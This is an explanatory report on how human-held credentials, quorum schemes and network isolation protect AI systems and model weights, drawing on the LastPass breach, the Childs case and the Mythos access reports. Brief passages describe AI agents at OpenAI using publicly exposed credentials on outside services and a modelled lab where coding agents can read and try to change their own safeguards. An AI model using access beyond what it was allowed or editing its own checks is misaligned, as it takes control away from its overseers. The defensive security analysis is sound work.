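# Human-Held Credentials and Network Isolation in the Security of AI Systems

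## How access to an AI system runs through credentials held by people

The security of an AI system that runs on networked computers depends largely on who can sign in to administer it and on what it can exchange with other networks. People sign in with credentials, which prove to a computer that they have permission to act. A credential can be a password, a hardware security key that plugs into a laptop, a cryptographic key, or a token (a string of characters that a program sends with its requests). A person whose credential grants enough access can run the model, copy it, change it or switch it off, and often only a few people hold such a credential. Network isolation, meaning any limit on what a system can send to or receive from other networks, restricts what a thief can do with a stolen credential.

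### The parts of a networked AI system

The core of an AI system is its weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes them as billions of numerical parameters that represent the model's knowledge. The weights are files kept in storage. Machines with specialised processors load them into memory to compute answers.

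Other systems govern that work. The control plane controls who may do what and which machines run. A sign-in service checks people's identity. If the company rents its machines, an account with the cloud provider links the machines, storage, settings and billing. Backups hold copies of the weights and configuration. Customers use only the interface, which may be a chat page or an API (an address to which other programs send requests).

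*Baseline Security Controls*, a catalogue of protections from the American research organisation RAND, names four core elements of an AI system: algorithms, compute, data and "human talent", which covers every operator with privileged access. Including people seems right, since all the other parts accept commands from anyone who presents the right credential. RAND's claim that backups help prevent theft of the weights is less convincing, because a backup protects against loss and corruption but gives a thief another copy to target.

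A hypothetical company runs a 1-terabyte model on a rented cluster, a group of machines that work as one. Five administrators can sign in. Two of them also hold the root credential, which lets them create, change or cancel all the others. If the root credential is lost, the recovery codes go to a single phone.

### Credential, account and permission

An account is a system's record of a person or program. A credential proves that whoever is at the keyboard belongs to that account, and a permission is a rule about what the account may do. Ruth, one of the five administrators, has one account, two credentials (a password and a hardware key) and a long list of permissions. The company can cancel her key without changing her account, or remove a permission without disabling her key. Two people share the root account, so the company may not be able to tell from a log entry for "root" which of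 them acted.

Most administrators use "credential" for both a password or key and the record that binds it to an identity. In its *Glossary*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes widely used guidelines on digital identity, reserves the word for the record and calls the password or key an "authenticator."

A human-held credential is one that a particular person knows, carries or can unlock, but software also signs in, using machine credentials that work with no person present. For systems in operation, RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends a separate token for each application, with the fewest privileges it needs. AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by issuing commands, also hold such tokens. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) models a laboratory in which coding agents have access to some internal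 systems, can read the code of their own safeguards, and have the technical means to try to change it.

Machine credentials still depend on people, because somebody created each one or gave a program permission to create it. A credential can also end up with someone other than the party that received it. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* reports that in July 2026 AI agents under test at OpenAI found publicly exposed credentials and used them on four outside services.

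### One command, from sign-in to changed system

Suppose Ruth wants to replace the version of the model that customers use with a newer one.

To sign in, Ruth types her password and touches her hardware key. The sign-in service sends the key a random number, the key signs it with a secret that stays inside the device, and the service checks the signature. The number is new each time, so a recording of the exchange can't be used to sign in later. Under NIST's *Digital Identity Model*, the service must also confirm that the password and key belong to Ruth's account and that the account is still active.

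The sign-in service then sends the control plane an assertion, a statement that the user is Ruth, and the control plane opens a session. Her laptop receives a session secret, which NIST lists separately from passwords and keys because it serves only to keep an existing session going. Until the secret expires, a thief who copies it can use her session without her password or key. A short-lived secret soon stops working without anyone intervening, whereas a stolen password lets the thief impersonate her until someone resets it.

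Now she sends the command. On many clusters it goes to Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a group of machines, and the documentation of Kubernetes lays out what happens to it:

1. Authentication. The server works out which user sent the request. If it cannot, it rejects the request.
2. Authorization. The server looks for a policy that lets this user perform this action on this object. In the documentation's example, a user named Bob may read objects in one project. He cannot write to them, and he cannot read those of another project.
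3. Admission control. Further modules inspect the content of the request and can alter or reject it. A company could use this step to refuse any model version that lacks a valid signature.
4. Execution. The server writes the change to its store of settings, and the cluster's machines bring themselves into line with it.

An audit log records the sequence. At the second step, an administrator can set up several authorization modules, and approval from any one of them lets the request through to the third step, admission control, where a single rejection stops it. Admission control doesn't apply to requests that only read data, so a request for the passwords and tokens stored in the cluster faces two checks, while Ruth's update faces three.

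To finish the update, the machines must fetch the new weights from storage, which requires the serving program to present its own machine credential. The sign-in therefore depends on Ruth's password and key, the session on a token, and the loading of the weights on a second token that Ruth may never have seen. The permission check depends on a policy, not on any of her credentials, and anyone who can rewrite that policy can give themselves Ruth's permissions.

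### Where the chain ends

In the example company, whoever holds the root credential controls the policies. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, gives each new account a "root user" with complete access to everything in it, and advises customers to create an administrative user with fewer powers for daily work. According to Alestic's *reduce the risk of losing control of your AWS account* (2014), the holder of the root credentials can create and delete users, change the billing and close the account. AWS's *SEC01-BP02 Secure account root user and properties* states that in some cases security policies cannot constrain the root user.

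People forget passwords and lose keys, so every root credential needs a recovery method, and the chain of access ends with whoever controls that method. On AWS, anyone who can open the root user's mailbox can reset the password. Someone who has lost every registered device needs both the mailbox and the registered telephone number, so AWS says that no one person should have access to both. The security of the model therefore also depends on the company's mail, telephone and DNS providers. A company can also lock itself out if its mail server runs inside the account it needs to recover, because administrators can't read the recovery email until they regain access.

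The details of recovery procedures are easy to get wrong. On one page, AWS warns that registering more than one device for the root user turns off the recovery procedure for a lost device. On another, it recommends registering several devices and explains how to recover if all of them are lost, without mentioning this restriction. An administrator who relies on either page should test the procedure before an emergency.

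Recovery codes come in two main forms. NIST requires a saved code, which the holder prints or writes down and keeps offline, to contain at least 64 random bits, or about 18 billion billion possibilities. A code that a service sends on request by text, voice or email may have as few as six digits, or a million possibilities. The short code is acceptable because it expires and the service limits guesses, but its security relies mainly on only the right person receiving it. In the example company, two people hold the root credential, but a third person who answers the phone that receives the code can gain root access without either of them, as long as they can also open the mailbox if the provider requires it.

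### Theft and loss

A holder may not notice that a thief has copied a credential, because the holder still has it. The remedy is to revoke the credential so that it stops working. If the holder loses a credential instead, perhaps nobody has it, and the remedy is recovery.

In practice, it is hard to tell whether a missing hardware key has been lost or stolen, and NIST tells organisations to assume it was stolen. It also judges that leaving a compromised authenticator active usually does more harm than cancelling a good one by mistake. That is clearly correct for Ruth's key, since a root holder can issue her another within the hour. It is harder to accept for the root credential, because nobody inside the company has the authority to reissue it, and a mistaken cancellation can end in lockout, where the rightful operators cannot use their own system. Protecting against loss also increases the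 risk of theft, because each spare key or printed code is another object to steal.

### What a holder can do

The damage a thief can do with a stolen credential depends on its permissions. Suppose the company lets all five administrators read the weights, install new versions and stop machines, but only root can manage accounts and permissions. A thief with one administrator's credential could then do any of the first three, but would need root access to change accounts or permissions.

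| Credential | Use the model | Copy the weights | Change the model | Stop the system | Lock others out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer's API key | yes | no | no | no | no |
| The serving program's storage token | yes, from a copy | yes | no | no | no |
| An administrator's sign-in or session token | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The root credential | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The recovery telephone | after recovery | after recovery | after recovery | after recovery | after recovery |

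Using the model is the least of these powers, but its abuse is the best documented. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, reports that Google's threat analysts and its security firm Mandiant found intruders running language models on other companies' accounts. In some cases the charges passed $100,000 in a day. One intruder made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours. In several cases, intruders switched on AI services that the victims had never enabled. Another intruder kept creating and deleting service accounts to stay ahead of the controls, so the stolen access included the power to make new credentials.

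Copying the weights is worse, because revoking access does not recover the copy. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the weights the end product of a developer's entire investment and notes that many safeguards sit in the weights or in layers tightly coupled to them. Someone with the files can run the model on their own machines, where the company cannot monitor it, and can train the safeguards away. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. Google's analysts have since reported thefts of organisations' proprietary AI models, according to Techzine's *Google: hackers built an attack campaign in six hours using AI*, but that article does not specify whether the thieves took weights. The lack of confirmed cases offers little reassurance, since a victim may not notice that weights were copied and has reasons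 not to disclose it.

A model that has been changed can keep answering customers with no visible sign of the change, so RAND recommends checking the weights regularly against hashes (short fingerprints of a file) and digital signatures. A shutdown is easier to notice. If one of the five administrators stops the machines, a root holder can restart them and cancel that person's account, but nobody in the company can override the root holder in this way. Whoever holds the root credential can delete all five accounts, send the recovery codes to a different phone, and close the cloud account along with any backups inside it.

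### Network isolation as the second line

To steal from an AI system remotely, a thief needs his commands to reach it and what he takes to leave it, and network isolation restricts both. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) considers an intruder who already controls a model server and can read the weights unencrypted. Because he is not in the building, he has to send them out over the server's own network. Sending the example company's 1 terabyte takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. If the company limits outgoing traffic, or egress, to 10 megabits per second, it takes more than nine days, and somebody may notice in that time. The laboratory in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* combines hardware keys and short sessions for privileged users with separated networks and egress limits on employees' devices. Even so, its design does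 not aim to withstand sophisticated insiders or nation-states. Egress limits can also depend on credentials. On a rented cluster, the limit is usually a setting in the same cloud account, so a thief with the root credential can lift it, although one who has only the serving program's token cannot.

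## What goes wrong when only a few people hold the access

In the example company, any of five administrators can copy, change or stop the model, and two of them can also cancel everyone else's access. Giving more people either kind of access increases the risk of theft, because a thief needs to reach only one of them, but reduces the risk that the company loses control, which happens only when it can't reach any of them.

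### Counting the people who can act

Access to an action is concentrated when n, the number of people who hold a credential for it, is small. A company has to count n separately for each action, since the people who can stop a machine may not be the people who can close the cloud account. An action goes through only when at least k of its holders take part. A thief therefore needs k credentials, and the company can no longer take the action once n − k + 1 holders are gone, because fewer than k remain.

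Any of the company's five administrators can stop the machines alone. A thief therefore needs only one credential, but the company can still stop the machines as long as one of the five remains. If all five had to agree, a thief would need five credentials, but the company couldn't shut the machines down if any one administrator failed to respond.

Access can be more concentrated than a staff list suggests. If five people share a password, any of them can change it and lock out the other four. Anyone who can open a shared recovery mailbox can reset the credentials of everyone who relies on it. If five people have separate hardware keys that all work through one supplier's sign-in service, an outage of that service locks out all five. A service that is down 0.1% of the time would lock them out for nearly nine hours a year.

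| Arrangement | What a thief needs | What locks the company out |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 1 credential | 1 person gone |
| Five holders with separate keys, each able to act alone | 1 credential | 5 people gone |
| The same five, with one recovery mailbox | 1 credential or the mailbox | 5 people gone |
| The same five, with one supplier's sign-in service | 1 credential or control of the service | 5 people gone or 1 outage |
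| Five holders of one shared password | the password | 5 people gone, or 1 who changes the password |
| Five holders who must all agree | 5 credentials | 1 person gone |

### The arithmetic of theft and loss

Suppose each of n holders can act alone. Let p be the chance that a thief gets a given holder's credential within a year, and q the chance that the holder becomes unavailable in that year, through death, a lost key or a quarrel with the employer. All n credentials stay safe with probability (1 − p)^n, so a thief gets at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. A lockout happens only if every holder becomes unavailable, which has probability q^n. Both formulas assume that the risks to different holders are independent.

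With p at 2% and q at 5%, which are illustrative figures, the results are:

| Holders | At least one credential stolen | No holder available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 0.25% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 0.0125% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 0.00003% |
| 10 | 18.3% | practically zero |

Each new holder adds nearly the same amount to the risk of theft and cuts the risk of lockout to a twentieth of what it was. A second holder adds about 2 percentage points of theft risk and removes 4.75 points of lockout risk, which is worthwhile unless a theft would do more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a lockout. A third holder adds almost another 2 points and removes only 0.24, which is worthwhile only if a lockout would do at least eight times as much harm as a theft. For a fourth holder, a lockout would have to do about 160 times as much harm. On these figures, most companies should want two or three people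 who can act alone, and a company that fears theft of its weights far more than a few days without control might reasonably stop at one or two.

The lockout column is probably too pessimistic for a company that replaces people quickly. It counts a year as a lockout if one holder leaves in January and the other in November, even if the first was replaced in February. If a replacement takes a week, the chance that both holders are missing at the same time falls from 0.25% to about 0.01%. Quick replacement doesn't reduce the risk of theft in the same way, because one stolen credential is enough, whenever the theft happens.

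If each holder can act alone, changing the number of holders cannot lower both risks at once. Threshold schemes, which require several holders to act together, are meant to avoid this tradeoff.

### When holders fail together

The lockout figures for three or more holders are tiny because they are calculated as if each holder's risk were independent, but holders often share risks. A round of layoffs can remove a whole team, and an outage at the sign-in service locks everyone out. If such a shared event has a 0.5% chance of happening each year, five holders face a lockout risk of just over 0.5%, about 16,000 times the figure in the table. A second sign-in method that doesn't depend on the same supplier would reduce that risk far more than a sixth holder, who would make no noticeable difference.

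For theft, however, dependence can lower the risk. If all five credentials were always stolen together or not at all, the chance of at least one theft would be 2%, not 9.6%. This helps little in practice, because the habits that make thefts coincide also tend to raise p for every holder, and an attacker can choose which holder to target.

LastPass sells software that keeps its customers' passwords in encrypted files called vaults. In 2022 an intruder copied a backup of its customer database. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, describes the breach in *Penalty Notice LastPass UK Limited* (2025) and fined the company £1,228,283.

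Reading LastPass's cloud backup required an access key for the storage and a second key for the data. LastPass stored the data key only in encrypted form, and four senior engineers kept the means of decrypting it in their own work vaults. On paper this was careful, because the secrets were stored separately and only four people could combine them.

In August 2022 an intruder took over a LastPass developer's laptop and copied 14 of about 200 collections of source code, along with the encrypted data key. LastPass noticed the break-in but believed the data key was safe, partly because only four people could decrypt it. On 12 August an intruder got into the home computer of one of the four, an engineer, through an outdated version of the film-streaming program Plex, and installed software that recorded keystrokes, including the engineer's master password. A copied browser cookie, which marked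 the device as trusted, let the intruder skip the second sign-in step. The engineer's work vault held both the storage access key and the means of decrypting the data key. The intruder copied the backup between 19 August and 22 September, obtaining the email addresses of about 1.6 million British customers and the vaults of about 1.2 million, whose stored passwords were still encrypted. The UK Information Commissioner's Office leaves open whether one group carried out both break-ins.

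LastPass said in a statement quoted by Computer Weekly that the attacker targeted the engineer, one of four key holders, because security controls protected the company's data centres. The p in the formula is therefore higher for people whose keys are worth stealing. If an attacker has a 20% chance against each of the four and tries them all, the chance of getting at least one key is 59%.

Company rules also exposed the four to the same kind of attack. LastPass let employees open their work vaults from personal devices, and many linked their work and private accounts so that one master password opened both, as the targeted engineer had done. A fifth holder under the same rules would have given the attacker another home computer to attack. LastPass banned linked accounts for its staff in May 2023 and finished issuing company-owned mobile devices at the end of 2024.

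The response also relied on very few people at LastPass. Amazon's monitoring flagged the intruder's activity on 15 October, and the analysts who received the alert wrote to a mailing list for the cloud infrastructure. Only one address on the list belonged to a LastPass engineer. The others belonged to staff of GoTo, a sister business from which LastPass was separating, and the two sides were unsure who should investigate. LastPass's security operations team learned of the alerts 18 days after the first one. The copying had ended by then, so the confusion delayed the warning to customers but did not cause the loss of their data.

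### A holder who refuses

San Francisco lost control of its network in 2008 without any theft. The California Court of Appeal's *P. v. Childs* (2013) describes how access to FiberWAN, the fibre-optic network that linked most city departments, shrank to one person. Terry Childs, the city's principal network engineer, built the network, and at first he and his assistant, Glacier Ybanez, both used its administrative password. When Ybanez returned in the spring of 2007 from many months on another assignment, Childs had changed the password and refused to give him the new one. Because the two men had shared a single password, Childs could shut Ybanez out by changing it.

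His manager, Herbert Tong, knew that Childs had become a "single point of failure" but avoided confronting him, because he feared that Childs would do less work and hoped to reassign him once the network was complete. Tong had two fallbacks. When Childs took extended time off, he left a sealed envelope that he said contained the passwords. Tong returned it unopened to show that he hadn't used them, so nobody checked whether they worked. Tong also counted on a feature of the equipment that lets someone with physical access set a new password. Childs disabled it on the devices in the city's departments because an intruder could have used it too, and Tong agreed to at least part of the change. On the core devices, where the feature couldn't be disabled, Childs kept the settings only in memory that goes blank when the power is off, so an attempt to reset the password would have erased them.

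On 9 July 2008 the city reassigned Childs and asked him for the password. He first claimed he no longer had access, then gave passwords he knew were wrong. For twelve days nobody else could administer the network. It kept running, but the city could not diagnose faults, change settings or connect new departments. The city also had to postpone maintenance on the data centre's power supply, because switching off the power might have wiped the network's settings. Childs gave the passwords to the mayor on 21 July.

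The city paid consultants $646,000 to evaluate the network and spent another $220,000 worth of staff time regaining access. A jury convicted Childs of denying computer services to an authorised user. The court sentenced him to four years in prison and ordered him to pay almost $1.5 million in restitution. The California Court of Appeal upheld the conviction and the restitution order.

The formula treats q as fixed for each person, but a sole holder has more to gain by refusing. If one of five administrators withholds a password, he achieves very little because the other four can carry on. Childs could stop the city from managing its network, and the prosecution argued that he saw this as job security. When colleagues heard about possible layoffs, he told one of them that he had "the keys to the kingdom", a remark he later described as a joke about his skill. His manager was also reluctant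 to challenge him because the city depended on him. So q probably rises as n falls to one, and the 5% in the table may understate the risk of relying on a single person.

### Access through a contractor

Many organisations had access to Claude Mythos Preview at the time of its reported misuse in April 2026. Its developer, Anthropic, had kept it from general release because it was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), Anthropic gave access to 11 outside launch partners and about 40 other organisations so they could repair their own software first.

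Anthropic's statements confirm an investigation, but not who got in or how. A spokesperson told CBS News that the company was looking into a report of unauthorised access through one of its third-party vendor environments, meaning systems that an outside supplier uses for its work with Anthropic (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*). The spokesperson said the company had so far detected no breach beyond that environment and no compromise of its own systems.

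The rest comes from Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), which relied on an unnamed person and on documents its reporters saw. The person said a handful of members of a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced its limited release and had used it regularly since. The group supported this with screenshots and a live demonstration, so the evidence that it had access is stronger than one person's word. According to SiliconANGLE's summary of the report, *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), the group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. It located the model with the help of data from a breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training company. The source also claimed that the group could use other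 unreleased Anthropic models, but there is less evidence for this.

*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, who said a leak was bound to happen. He estimated that thousands of people at the permitted companies had access and argued that each additional person made a leak more likely. Even if 3,000 careful users each have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of having a credential stolen in a year, the formula gives a 95% chance of at least one theft.

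But if Bloomberg's source is right, the group got in through a contractor that tests models, so a shorter list of partner companies would not have kept it out. The contractor's staff should also have been counted among the people with access. If a credential issued for one evaluation could also reach an unreleased model at a guessable address, its permissions were too broad, however many people held one.

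### Whether fewer holders is safer

Security specialists often advise companies to reduce the number of people with access, and the case for this is strong when access lets people copy a model's weights. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways an attacker might steal the weights. Nine of them exploit people or their credentials, including bribery, extortion, tricking someone into giving up a password, and getting an accomplice hired. Most of these nine become easier when more people have access. The experts disagreed about many of the other routes but generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk.

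A company can also reduce the number of people who can read the weights with little disruption. RAND notes that most uses of the weights do not require full read access, so staff can work through interfaces that make copying difficult. The model's architecture is harder to keep secret because many more people need to know it. The model can still answer customers when the only person allowed to copy the weights is ill. Few companies need five people with permission to copy the weights, and the example company would benefit from removing that permission from most of its administrators.

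The advice to cut the number of holders is weaker when there are already few. LastPass had only four, and the small number contributed to the company's belief that a stolen key was still safe. If each holder has a 2% chance per year of having the key stolen, going from four holders to two lowers the yearly chance of theft from 7.8% to 4.0%. Keeping all four but reducing each holder's risk to 0.5%, for example by keeping the keys off home computers, lowers it to 2.0%. A company can do both, but unlike cutting holders, banning private devices doesn't raise the risk of a lockout.

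Childs defended himself at trial with an extreme version of the same advice. He testified that he had restricted access to protect a network his managers did not take seriously enough, and argued that nobody else in the department was competent to run it. Part of his defence was reasonable. A defence expert testified that managers should not normally have administrative access, and three experts thought it unwise to give out a password over a speakerphone, as the city had asked him to do. But this did not justify leaving the city with no other engineer who could get in. After the city regained control, it gave several engineers access and again kept a copy of the settings on a server they could reach.

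It is usually better for more people to be able to stop a system. A thief who can only stop the model causes an outage that a root holder can reverse, while a misbehaving model that the company can't stop may do lasting harm. The company may also need to stop the model quickly, which makes q much larger than 5%. If each administrator has an even chance of answering within ten minutes at night, the chance that nobody answers is 25% with two administrators and about 3% with five. The example company could let all five stop the machines but only one or two copy the weights. It can't separate these powers for holders of the root credential, which grants both.

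## Requiring several people to act together

In the example company, either of two people can use the root credential alone. If the company requires any three of five people to agree, a thief needs three credentials, and the company can lose two holders and still act. Companies enforce such rules in three ways. With dual authorization, software holds a command until a second authorized person approves it. A threshold scheme splits a secret, such as the key that decrypts the weights, into shares, and the whole secret exists only once enough holders combine them. With threshold signatures, holders sign a message jointly without ever assembling the signing key.

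### Dual authorization

Suppose Ruth asks to copy the weights to another cluster. The control plane records her request and holds it until a second administrator signs in with his own credentials, reads it and approves it. The control plane then runs the copy. Both people use their ordinary accounts, so a company can add this approval rule to a system it already has, and the log shows both names.

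The rule is only a setting, so a root holder can delete it, or create a second account and use it to approve his own request. The company therefore has to require two people for creating accounts, changing the list of approvers and editing the rule itself. It also has to split the root credential, for example by giving one person the password and another the hardware key, and make sure that neither can recover both.

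### Shamir's threshold scheme

A threshold scheme has no setting that someone could delete. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) describes one that is still widely used. The paper starts from a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that any six of them can open but no five can. If they use padlocks, every group of five must lack the key to at least one lock. Two different groups can't lack the key to the same lock, because together they include at least six people, who must be able to open the cabinet. There are 462 groups of five, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys.

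Shamir's scheme uses a polynomial instead of locks. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and k determine a polynomial with k coefficients. To split a secret so that any k people can rebuild it, a computer uses the secret as the constant coefficient, which is the polynomial's value at x = 0, and picks the other k − 1 coefficients at random. Each holder receives a different point on the curve.

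Suppose the secret is 13 and any three of five holders should be able to rebuild it. The computer works modulo 17, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. It picks 10 and 2 at random as coefficients, so the polynomial is f(x) = 13 + 10x + 2x^2.

| Holder (x) | f(x) in ordinary arithmetic | Share (remainder after dividing by 17) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 8 |
| 2 | 41 | 7 |
| 3 | 61 | 10 |
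| 4 | 85 | 0 |
| 5 | 113 | 11 |

Holders 1, 3 and 5 now combine their shares. Lagrange interpolation, a standard formula, gives the value at x = 0 as a weighted sum of the shares. Holder 1's weight is (0 − 3)(0 − 5) divided by (1 − 3)(1 − 5), or 15/8. Modulo 17, dividing by 8 is the same as multiplying by 15, because 8 × 15 = 120 leaves a remainder of 1. The weight is therefore 15 × 15 = 225, which leaves a remainder of 4. The same steps give weights of 3 for holder 3 and 11 for holder 5. Multiplying each weight by the holder's share and adding the results gives 4 × 8 + 3 × 10 + 11 × 11 = 183, which leaves a remainder of 13, the secret.

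A thief who has only the shares of holders 1 and 3 can compute 4 × 8 + 3 × 10 = 62, which is 11 modulo 17. If holder 5's share is s, the secret is 11 + 11s modulo 17. When s is 0 the secret is 11, when s is 1 it is 5, and when s is 11 it is 13. As s runs from 0 to 16, the secret takes each value from 0 to 16 exactly once. The computer chose the coefficients at random, so every value of s is equally likely, and the thief still has only a 1 in 17 chance of guessing the secret.

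The remainders are essential to keeping the secret hidden. If the shares were ordinary whole numbers instead, the same two holders would have 25 and 61, and a thief who stole both could work out that the secret is 7 plus three times the last coefficient. If he also knew that no coefficient was negative, he could narrow the secret to 7, 10, 13, 16 or 19.

Real systems use a far larger prime than 17 and typically split a key of 128 or 256 bits. Each share is as long as the secret itself, so splitting 1 terabyte of weights among five people would produce 5 terabytes of shares. Encrypting the weights and splitting only the key is much simpler.

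The scheme has two practical weaknesses. The first is that a holder can spoil the result by contributing a wrong share without revealing himself. If holder 5 gives 12 instead of 11, the group computes 7 and can't tell who lied. This is a realistic worry, since San Francisco's network engineer gave his employer false passwords in 2008. Extended versions of the scheme let the group check each share. The second weakness is the machine that rebuilds the secret. Shamir imagines a device that signs company cheques after three executives insert their cards, then destroys its temporary copy of the key. The device stores no secret between uses, so he says it needs no protection against inspection. But an intruder who has altered the device can keep the key the next time three honest executives insert their cards.

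### Signing without assembling the key

Threshold signatures remove that moment of exposure. In one common type of digital signature, the signer computes s = r + cx, where x is the secret key, r is a fresh random number and c is a number derived from the message. The formula only multiplies x by c and adds r, so each holder can compute part of s from a share of x.

With the shares above, let c be 4, and let holders 1, 3 and 5 pick the random numbers 2, 6 and 5. Each multiplies c by his weight and his share, then adds his random number. Modulo 17, holder 1 gets 2 + 4 × 4 × 8, which leaves 11. Holder 3 gets 7 and holder 5 gets 13. The three results add up to 31, which leaves 14. Someone who held the whole key, 13, and used the sum of the random numbers, also 13, would have computed 13 + 4 × 13 = 65, which leaves 14 too. The signature is the same, but no machine held the whole key while producing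 it. Working protocols add steps to stop a dishonest signer from choosing his random number after seeing the others', and they can also create the key in shares from the start.

If the example company's cluster refuses unsigned versions of the model, this method would require three people to sign every new version. It can't protect the weights in the same way while the model is running, because a thief who controls a model server can read them unencrypted without any shares.

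### Theft and loss with a quorum

With the same figures for each holder as before, a 2% yearly chance of theft and a 5% chance of becoming unavailable, the chance that a thief gets at least three of five credentials is

10 × 0.02^3 × 0.98^2 + 5 × 0.02^4 × 0.98 + 0.02^5 = about 0.008%,

where 10 is the number of ways to choose three holders from five. Putting 5% and 95% in place of 2% and 98% gives the chance that at least three holders are missing, about 0.12%.

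| Rule | Enough credentials stolen | Too few holders available |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 2% | 5% |
| Any 1 of 5 | 9.6% | 0.00003% |
| Both of 2 | 0.04% | 9.8% |
| Any 2 of 3 | 0.12% | 0.73% |
| Any 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 0.12% |
| Any 4 of 5 | 0.00008% | 2.3% |
| All 5 | practically zero | 22.6% |

Requiring any three of five holders to act together cuts the risk of theft to about 1/260 of what it is with a single holder, and the risk of lockout to about 1/43. A small company might first apply dual authorization by requiring both of two people, but this nearly doubles the risk of lockout compared with a single holder, so a third approver who can stand in for either is well worth having.

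A quorum would also have helped LastPass. An attacker with a 20% chance of stealing the credential of each of its four key holders has a 59% chance of getting at least one credential, an 18% chance of getting at least two, and a 2.7% chance of getting at least three.

These figures assume that thefts are independent. If there is also a 0.5% yearly chance of one event that exposes all five holders, such as a flaw in the hardware key they all use, the risk of theft rises from 0.008% to about 0.51%, and the shared event accounts for more than 98% of it. Requiring four holders instead of three would barely change the risk of theft but would raise the risk of lockout from 0.12% to 2.3%. Cutting the shared risk to 0.05%, perhaps by buying keys from several makers and keeping shares off any common system, would reduce the total risk of theft to about 0.06%. Once a company has a reasonable quorum,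 it should focus on making the holders' risks independent.

A thief can also collect shares over time. If the company never changes them, the chance that a thief collects three of the five within five years is about 0.76%. Shamir recommends issuing new shares of the same secret from a new random polynomial. For example, 13 + 11x + 3x^2 gives the five holders 10, 13, 5, 3 and 7. A thief who combines the old shares of holders 1 and 3 with the new share of holder 5 computes 3 instead of the secret, 13. Renewing the shares once a year cuts the five-year risk to about 0.04%, provided the holders destroy their old shares, since any three old shares can still rebuild the secret.

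### The key ceremonies for the internet's root

The best-documented quorum protects the domain name system, which translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Digital signatures let a computer check that nobody has forged an answer, and the chain of signatures begins with one key for the root of the system. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets out how the operator, PTI, must guard that key.

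The key is held in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that sign without releasing the key. To activate one, three of seven "crypto officers" must have their credentials inserted one at a time, and enough of them must stay present while it is active. The officers, who hold keys to safe deposit boxes, must come from separate organisations unaffiliated with PTI, Verisign or ICANN, which contracts PTI to do the work. The public policy document gives the same PIN, 11223344, for every smartcard, so the protection comes entirely from the building, the safes and the need for several people to be present.

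Seven other outsiders hold recovery shares, and any five of them can rebuild the key that protects the backups. With the illustrative figures above, a three-of-seven rule has a 0.026% risk of theft and a 0.0006% risk of lockout, while a five-of-seven rule has almost no risk of theft and a 0.38% risk of lockout. The stricter rule makes sense for recovery because PTI needs those shares only if its working devices also fail. If three recovery holders lose their shares, the remaining four can't rebuild the key, and the problem might go unnoticed for years. IANA therefore requires each holder to prove once a year that they still have their share.

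According to BTW Media's *DNSSEC key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes*, the arrangement also keeps the activation credentials separate from physical access, operation of the equipment and administration of the ceremony. Three officers who conspired would still need someone to let them into the facility and the safes. PTI's staff control the building but can't activate the key. Outsiders can also check the process using the scripts, audit logs and photographs of past ceremonies on IANA's *DNSSEC Information*.

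All this is slow. The operator must be able to hold a ceremony at 30 days' notice. It can tolerate the delay because it signs in advance. Each signature is valid for at most 21 days, but a ceremony can produce signatures that expire up to 180 days after it is held. In April 2020, early in the coronavirus pandemic, IANA revised the policy to cover signing further ahead when there is reasonable doubt that later ceremonies can take place. The policy also requires emergency procedures for a ceremony that too few officers can attend. An AI company could copy this approach for a master key it needs a few times a year, but not for weights that its researchers load every day.

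### Two-person rules for model weights

For daily work, AI developers use dual authorization. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* lists two-party authorization for access to weights among more than 100 security controls. ASL-3 is the company's name for the protections it applies to models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. According to a 2025 Anthropic report on those protections, an employee who needs the weights signs in with a physical security key, gives a reason and gets a second person's authorization at the time of the request, and the permission then expires automatically.

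The report says the procedure makes it less likely that one compromised account will expose the weights. It claims much less about dishonest staff. The ASL-3 standard covers "basic" insiders, defined as people without access to the systems that process the weights. It classes anyone who has lasting access, or can request temporary access, as a "sophisticated" insider and puts that risk out of scope. The standard therefore does not cover malice by anyone who can use the two-party procedure. Anthropic also lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its unfinished work. If one person can use a bypass alone, a thief needs only that person's credential.

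According to OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*, the company similarly requires several parties to approve access to storage that holds weights, and this access lapses unless renewed. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI also advises multi-party approval for sensitive actions more generally.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies and security specialists, has made a stricter proposal. SL5 is the highest of RAND's five security levels, meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft, adopts NIST's rule that two authorised people must approve certain commands. Under the draft, companies would apply the rule above all to operations on the most capable models and on the keys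 that protect them, and would enforce it with either split secrets or approval software.

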